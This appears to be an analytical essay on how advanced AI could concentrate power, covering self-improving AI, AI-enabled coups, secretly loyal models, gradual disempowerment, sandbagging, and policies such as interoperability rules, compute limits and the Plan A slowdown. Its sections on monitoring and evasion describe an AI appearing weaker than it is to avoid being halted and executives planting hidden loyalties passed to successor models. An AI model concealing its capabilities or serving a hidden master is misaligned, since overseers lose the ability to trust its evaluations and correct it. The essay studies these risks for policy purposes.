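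That reply makes copying more plausible, but only by having the AI make most of the decisions. The majority can match a defector by automating too, but then they are no longer using AI to augment people. Christiano himself worried that people might hand resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time but turned out not to share their goals.

Copying also doesn't help the victim of a purely destructive attack, and "the majority" is usually many separate actors who must each decide to copy. Even where copying works, it may protect the wrong balance of power. If two rival states both replace their soldiers with robots, neither gains on the other, but the citizens of both lose an army that might have refused to fire on them.

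### An AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest version of this problem in the essay that Meta published. He writes that once AI can improve itself, any developer that doesn't let its system direct substantial computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. Such a system might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else combined using a fraction of the world's computers, becoming the single superintelligence that his plan is meant to prevent.

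He suggests two remedies. Several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so their systems could check one another. But he doesn't think people can rely on those systems being benevolent, so he also wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting a large majority of that capacity to goals that people choose.

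The second remedy depends on who gets the improvements. If a system becomes 100 times as efficient and everybody else's AI stays the same, the system needs only about 1% of the world's computing power to match the other 99%. With 10%, it would have 1,000 units of effective computing power against everyone else's 90. Holding a large majority of the hardware doesn't help people in that situation. But if the improvements spread to all AI immediately, people who direct 90% of the hardware still direct 90% of the effective computing power.

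So sharing discoveries matters more than dividing up the computers, and Zuckerberg's plan doesn't require developers to share their discoveries. He expects competitors to copy innovations within months. At the sixfold yearly progress in algorithms described earlier, a hundredfold gain would take about two and a half years, which leaves competitors time to copy each advance. If AI self-improvement produced the same gain in a few weeks, copying within months would be too late.

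Zuckerberg's first remedy would preserve a balance among developers, which may be worth having. But ordinary people would still depend on those developers to keep using most of their computing power for their users' goals, despite the competitive pressure he describes. He adds that developers should watch self-improving systems closely and coordinate if they see signs of harm. By his own reasoning, a developer that slowed down in response would fall behind unless the others did too.

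### Losing the people who might refuse

A ruler may want to replace people even if AI does the work more slowly or less well, because AI might obey orders that people would refuse. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies three risk factors:

- An institution's leaders could have a workforce of AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else.
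- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This protection is stronger when a coup needs more people. Suppose each person a plot needs has an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 if the plot needs 1,000 people, about 60% if it needs 50, and 95% if it needs five. Real soldiers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a plotter gains by needing fewer people.

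A plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Robots could make a coup possible even if nobody is planning one when they arrive. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to its operators. To replace soldiers who would refuse illegal orders, an autonomous system would sometimes have to reject an order that its commander insists is legal. Both armies and voters may be reluctant to give a machine that power.

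Civil servants also restrain leaders, though in less dramatic ways. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A leader with unlimited AI officials could investigate every opponent's tax returns for the past ten years without breaking any law. Human officials asked to do this might stall, resign or tell a journalist.

If an AI company's researchers were all AI systems, an executive could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, one of which might eventually run military equipment. Outside auditors could miss the loyalty if they had weaker AI than the company or couldn't examine the models' inner workings and training data.

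Spreading AI widely helps with some of these risks. Forethought agrees that people could keep one another in check if everyone had the same powerful abilities, and it wants developers to share those abilities with several independent parties. Auditors with better AI would also be more likely to find a secret loyalty. But wide access does little about a robot army that openly obeys one person, because citizens still couldn't persuade the robots to disobey, even with the help of an excellent AI lawyer.

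The report concerns AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The most direct ways of doing so also require robots that can fully replace soldiers. Neither exists yet, though AI has begun to surpass experts in some areas.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because people have implicit influence, since economies, cultures and states rely on their work and thought. As AI takes over that work, the implicit influence disappears, and the explicit controls may weaken with it.

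This resembles Drago and Laine's oil-state argument, but Kulveit and colleagues extend it to culture and stress that losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, a company that earns more by removing human oversight can spend the money lobbying for looser rules that would let its competitors do the same.

The distinction between augmentation and automation may also blur without anyone choosing to automate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous agents. These teams would count as augmentation, but their human members might defer to the AI so much that the team's output no longer reflects their values. If such teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from what anybody wants.

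Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how long needing each other can protect the weaker side. The model has humans bargaining with AI, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other side is whoever controls it. The rest of the population can then be sure of staying as well off as before AI, without relying on the controllers' goodwill, only while

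x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources the population needs to be as well off as before. The controllers' independence, θ, is the fraction of their potential output they could produce without the population's help, and γ is the fraction they would lose if bargaining failed and the population resisted.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in ordinary people's hands, so that they need only 10% of the total. Their work alone can protect them until the controllers can produce 90% of potential output without it. Once the controllers need no workers, people must be able to inflict losses of more than 10% to stay protected. If they can inflict losses of 20%, and potential output then quadruples while the damage they can do stays the same size, that damage falls to 5% of potential output. This is too little to protect them unless their needs also take fewer resources to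 meet by then.

Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. Each side can count only on what it would have if the talks failed, so controllers with enough bargaining power could push people below their old standard of living while still depending on them. Being needed also protects people only if others can't easily undercut them. If ten towns can each supply the technicians for a data centre, they will bid against one another until none has any leverage. A union covering all ten could bargain successfully, but it might do nothing for an eleventh town with no technicians.

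These results rest on an assumption that Mohseni states but doesn't try to prove, that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people and be less vulnerable to them. That assumption could fail if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Others would also be no worse off than before if controllers could get everything they wanted without taking anyone's land, energy or materials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios more generally for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

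The model is most worrying when the controllers' goals have no limit. A ruler who wants never to lose power has reason to see any resources that other people hold as a threat. A business owner who wants a comfortable life, however, might happily leave 10% of the world's resources to others, especially if the owner feels some goodwill towards them.

### Why replacing people may fail or take years

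An organisation without people still has to wait for deliveries, construction and experiments, and Amdahl's law applies to these delays too. Suppose physical steps take up 20% of a project's time and human decisions another 10%. With infinitely fast AI, an organisation that kept its people could work 3.3 times as fast as before, and one that replaced them could work five times as fast. Replacing the people therefore makes the work 1.5 times as fast, which is a useful advantage but far smaller than the hundredfold gaps in the earlier table.

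Physical limits can become less restrictive, however. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots that built more robots would also speed up construction, though the first factories would still take time to build.

AI doesn't yet seem able to take over AI research, the work that would speed up everything else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which would be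 a serious problem for an owner with no human researchers left to check its claims.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but much real research isn't like that. Ordinary office work is also harder to hand over than test scores suggest. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

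These tests show what AI could do in late 2026, and that can change within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Google DeepMind has set two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that the company will report crossing such a threshold by the end of 2027.

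The human share of AI research is falling in any case. Anthropic's AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work autonomously in August 2026. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work could go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of that 74%, so the true limit is higher. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating these ratings would show which tasks still slow down the rest, although the ratings are judgements and don't measure time.

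Unreliable agents are a particular problem for someone planning a coup. A company can test AI accountants alongside human ones for a year and keep whichever do better, but a plotter can't rehearse openly and has to rely on thousands of systems behaving as intended in a situation they have never faced. The 2026 experiments with teams of AI copies, in which agents overlooked harm because each left it to the others, suggest there is a real risk that they won't. Agents that misbehave during a coup could also do great damage even if the plotter fails.

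Rivals may also respond before the actor benefits from automation. A company that dismisses its staff still needs chips, electricity and customers, and others can cut off its access to all three. Foreign states may have nuclear weapons, and other developers may have models good enough to help investigators if the leader is only modestly ahead.

### Could others notice in time?

How long the others have to respond depends on how much stronger they are and how fast the defector grows. If the others together are nine times as strong and their strength stays constant, a defector that doubles its strength every six months needs about 19 months to catch up. A defector that doubles every month needs just over three. Quarterly reports followed by two months of negotiations would be fast enough in the first case but too slow in the second.

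Building a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes many people, and some of them talk. Automation removes those witnesses. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that nothing required AI companies to tell the public how capable their internal models were. It recommended that developers share what their models can do, how the models should behave and how the company is using its computing power. Information about computing power may be the most useful to outsiders watching for a defection, because it could reveal that a company had moved most of its computers from serving customers to an undisclosed internal project.

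Tests of an AI's abilities give less reliable warning than they appear to. Mohseni shows that if others would halt a very capable system once they recognised it, the system does better by appearing weaker, provided that it gives up little by hiding its abilities and the attempt is unlikely to fail. This is true even of an AI with good intentions, if it values being allowed to continue. Owners have the same incentive to make their systems appear weaker. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. Any AI used for monitoring should come from outside the group of systems it monitors, because otherwise a problem that spreads among those systems would also spread to the monitors.

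Detecting a defection helps only if others can still respond. Chip suppliers need to be willing to stop deliveries, and an army needs enough human soldiers outside the defector's control. The other actors also need to agree beforehand on what they will respond to, since a defector that doubles every month gains from every week they spend arguing.

In Mohseni's model, an actor whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the others may halt its progress even when both sides would have gained from letting it continue. A binding commitment would avoid that loss, but the others have to secure it while they can still halt the actor's progress, because they could put little trust in a promise made later.

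Replacing people gradually leaves more time to respond but no obvious moment to do it. A government that replaced 3% of its remaining soldiers and officials with AI every year would have 54% of them left after 20 years, and no single year's cuts would look like a seizure of power. Counting how many people would have to cooperate before an illegal order took effect would reveal the change, but testing the AI more carefully wouldn't.

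## Which policies could make wide access a real check on power?

Spreading AI tools leaves several of the seven conditions unmet, and proposals aim to meet most of those. The proposals differ most in who would enforce them against the strongest actor. A regulator can fine a company, but only judges, legislators, voters and soldiers can stop a government that breaks its own rules on military AI. AI may have replaced some of the soldiers by then, which could weaken that check.

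### Opening up the platforms

Buterin argues in *Balance of power* that governments should force technology to spread. They could require products to work with competitors' products, tax companies for keeping technology proprietary, and protect people whose products connect to a platform without its owner's permission. These measures would give users more control over their tools and make it harder for a leader to extend its advantage.

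The European Union has made substantial progress on the first of these. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give developers free and effective access to features that its Android operating system controls. This access matters because an AI assistant that can't hear its user call it or act inside other apps is of little use as an agent, however good its model is. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what the requirement means for AI. BTW Media reports that rival assistants must get access to 11 Android functions on terms comparable with those for Gemini, Google's own assistant. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027.

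A decision on the same day requires Google to give other search engines, including chatbots that search the web, anonymised records of what people search for and click on. Google does not have to share its algorithms. Only Google can collect this search data at scale, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

The working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) called the draft Android rules well targeted. The final version is weaker in one respect, because developers need certification from Google to use five of the features, as Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports. An assistant that can act across a person's apps should be checked, but an independent body could do this and, unlike Google, would have no competing product to protect. In September, Google asked an EU court to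 annul the decision, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force.

The Commission has power over Google because Google wants to do business in Europe, but it has no such power over the American government. The Android decision also only gets a rival assistant onto the phone, and its maker still has to build or rent the model behind it.

Buterin's tax would give companies a reason to share the models themselves, since a company would pay less the more of its technology it shared. But if secrecy earns a company $10 billion a year and a 5% tax on $50 billion of sales costs it $2.5 billion, it will pay the tax and keep its secrets. The tax would work best on companies that gain least from secrecy. Officials would also have to judge how proprietary each product is.

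Connecting to a platform without its permission needs less from the state, which only has to stop platforms from suing. For example, a person's agent could log in to a social network and hide the adverts. The platform would try to block the agent, and it has more engineers than its users do. Fraudsters could also use the legal protection to collect people's data.

People also need to be able to leave a provider without starting again. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people who have supplied personal data to one company take it to another in a machine-readable form. But under European regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover what a company has inferred, so someone who switched after two years could lose what their agent had worked out about which clients pay late and which emails can wait. A right to move an agent would have to cover its memory and instructions, in a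 format competitors can read, and the resulting file would be valuable to a thief. Portability also helps only when a better provider is available, so it would do little against a government order that bound every provider.

### Sharing the strongest models

Forethought proposes deciding who gets each frontier AI ability based on what it could be used for. The public should normally get AI that is good at strategy. If that is too risky, company employees, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties should still have it. Employees and auditors should share the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty the others can't detect. Hacking tools would go to defenders first. Military AI would not be shared widely, but several government bodies would oversee it.

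The proposal mainly addresses the gap between the leader and everyone else. Trusted outsiders would get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. They still wouldn't be equal, because an opposition party running ten copies of a model can't match a president's office running 100,000. Forethought accepts that rules against misuse would still matter if computing power stayed concentrated.

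In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg makes a narrower proposal that developers give the government unfinished models and send engineers. He doesn't say which parts of government would get the models. If only officials who answer to the president get them, the models strengthen the branch best placed to seize power. Giving the legislature's own technical staff the same access would reduce that danger, but it would also create more places from which a spy could steal the model.

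Forethought also wants armed forces to use AI systems from several independent developers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having put a secret loyalty into its product. A robot army with one supplier then has a 5% chance of being entirely compromised. With three suppliers, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 14%. Buying from several suppliers helps only if a third of the army can't seize power alone, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to do so. The suppliers must also be independent, because three companies that used the same AI to write their software could all pass on the same hidden flaw.

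A government could start buying this way without a new law, though it would pay more to make the systems work together. But the government is the strongest actor, and it would be policing itself. Forethought wants governments to use purchasing terms, regulation and legislation to impose the safeguards it proposes on developers. Legislators and courts would then have to impose those safeguards on governments.

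Boards raise a similar problem inside companies. Meta's independent directors are to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg urges other developers to do the same and says an industry-wide version would be useful. But he describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company", and directors who can lose their seats if they defy the founder are a limited check on him. Their reviews also cover only releases, while some of the greatest dangers come from models that a company keeps for internal use.

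### Who gets the computing power?

Zuckerberg doesn't say what percentage of their computing power companies should devote to people's own goals, or who should check that they do. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's policy suggestions include a law requiring developers to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research.

This would slow the growth of the leader's advantage. If a developer now uses 60% of its computing power for research, the limit would cut that to a third. By Tadepalli's formula, research would then go at about 61% of its old speed if the company kept the same staff, and at a third of its old speed if AI did all the work. But a company with ten times as many chips as its competitor would still have ten times as much computing power for research, so the rule would not reduce its existing advantage over smaller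 developers.

It would also be easy to evade, since a company could sell computing time to its own subsidiary and call the subsidiary a customer. To catch this, an enforcer would need to see what the chips were doing, and that access brings its own dangers.

Public computing would add capacity outside the large companies. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. In a letter published in August, Microsoft (2026) asks policymakers to expand computing for startups and researchers and to pay for shared datasets and tools. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it may benefit from that spending. Masoud (2026) suggests in *Diffuse and Democratize* that the United States and its allies pool their purchases.

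California made a modest start in 2025 with SB 53, a law that set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law made the work depend on funding.

At the sixfold yearly progress described earlier, a public cluster with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be about two and a half years behind, even if its researchers knew all the leader's methods. It might do more good by running existing open models for groups that can't afford to run them, such as legal aid offices that represent tenants. That would help with the problem of unequal benefit. The owner could still switch the cluster off, so users would be safer if universities and several levels of government shared ownership and users had contracts that courts could enforce.

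### Keeping people in the state

None of these measures stops a ruler from replacing the people who might refuse an order. Forethought suggests routing orders to military AI through several officials in the normal chain of command, or requiring several senior officials to approve them, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Who chooses these people matters as much as how many there are. Five generals the president appointed last month are a weaker check than two generals, a judge and a legislator from another party.

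Current law does little to limit how many people a state can replace with AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that one commander with 10,000 drones might meet. American law comes closest to setting such a limit for nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons.

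A legislature can enforce such limits by refusing to pay. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so a president can't keep paying soldiers without its agreement. Robots weaken this check because they need electricity and spare parts but no wages once the government has bought them. Legislators who want to keep their influence therefore need to guarantee the human posts before they pay for the machines.

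Such limits would make armies and ministries slower and more expensive, and a government facing a well-automated enemy would be tempted to suspend them. Forethought warns that power-seeking leaders can remove overcautious rules more easily because those rules reduce productivity so much.

The state could instead replace people with AI that refuses illegal orders. Somebody then has to decide what unclear laws mean. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it follows a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it decides for itself, it may act on a loophole nobody noticed. Forethought mainly advises testing the AI on as many strange cases as possible. Human soldiers face unclear laws too, but they don't all interpret them the same way, whereas thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake at once.

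### Copies that nobody can recall

Proposals to release AI openly conflict with proposals to share it under supervision. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* reports that thousands of versions without safeguards are already in circulation. Microsoft counters in its letter that openness lets many more people find weaknesses and build protections, and it argues for restrictions tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Restrictions that wait for such harms would come too late for an engineered pandemic, as would Zuckerberg's plan to wait for harmful examples.

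Supervised access avoids permanent mistakes, but someone can still cut users off, as Anthropic's customers found when the government suspended Fable 5. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release rather than treating openness as a goal in itself. Tiers are harder to apply to published weights than to hosted models. A provider can offer a hosted model's legal skills to everyone and its biology skills only to approved laboratories. Publishing the weights releases all of the model's skills at once, so the developer would have to keep dangerous knowledge out during training.

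A third option is to publish how developers train their models but keep the weights private.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who can take it away | If the model turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A working copy that they can modify | Nobody | Copies remain in use, with or without safeguards |
| Published research, private weights | Knowledge of how the developer built the model | Nobody, once the research is public | Building a copy takes a lot of computing power |
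| Supervised access for several parties | Use of the model, with monitoring | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | The supervisor can cut off access |

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the team behind a plan to slow AI development, defends this option. It argues that training code and data show whether a developer gave its AI a hidden agenda better than weights do, because weights are still mostly unreadable. One commenter would rather have the weights, since more of today's techniques for examining a model need them. A member of the team then conceded that most of the training data would sit in a database that outsiders couldn't read directly. Published research would help people judge whether to trust a provider, but they would still depend on that provider, because knowing how a company built its model doesn't let anyone else run it.

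### Would slowing down help?

Institutions need time to adopt these policies. The European Commission opened its Android proceedings in January 2026, and most of the changes are due in August 2027. In those 18 months, algorithms that improve sixfold a year would improve about 15-fold.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, therefore recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. People everywhere could use the resulting AI.

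Under the plan, the pause would also spread power, because a developer three months behind the leader would reach the fixed limit three months later and close the gap. Developers would have to publish nearly all their research, which would help others catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies are automating their own jobs first, and that it would be much better for the world if they automated those last. Nations would limit their economies to doubling at most once a year so that no country outgrew the rest.

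If the deal collapsed, everyone would have far more chips than before, so a new race could go even faster. The plan therefore puts new data centres where rivals could destroy them. This gives each government a way to punish the other for cheating.

The plan gives neither government a reason to protect the other's citizens. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. The plan allows some use with no stored records, but only up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. The limit for use with stored records is 100 billion, so if both limits were reached, about a millionth of the computing power would be fully private. China might notice if Washington secretly trained a forbidden model, but it has little reason to object if Washington reads Americans' conversations.

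Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on advanced open weights. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did.

Krier, who proposed the bargaining agents discussed earlier, thinks the plan gives the state tools for repression and wrongly treats concentrated power as a problem only with AI companies. The authors answer that the American government can already take control of a company's work or block a model, and that their plan would let the public see what officials see. The suspension of Fable 5 supports their first point. But an occasional order that customers notice immediately is easier to resist than permanent equipment for monitoring data centres. One author acknowledged that the plan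 would increase governments' involvement in AI, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

The plan also does little to keep people necessary. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Americans live very well on a "citizen's dividend", which Astral Codex Ten puts at $1.6 million a person in 2035, but they are in much the same position as the citizens of an oil state. With their work no longer needed, they would have to rely on elections, open research and competition between AI companies to protect them. The plan eventually gives AI the final say over nuclear weapons, so that it can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AI could replace an officer who might have refused, but only if researchers had learned to make it trustworthy. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks they won't learn this in time.

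The authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with everything in the plan but loves its push for transparency and diffusion.

Some of the smaller steps don't need China's agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of the plan's early proposals, which even the critical essay supports, is to limit the gap between the models developers use internally and the ones they offer everyone else. To enforce the limit, a government would need inspectors who could test the internal models. The legislature and independent auditors would need to see the results too, or the government would be the only outsider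 that knew how large the gap was.
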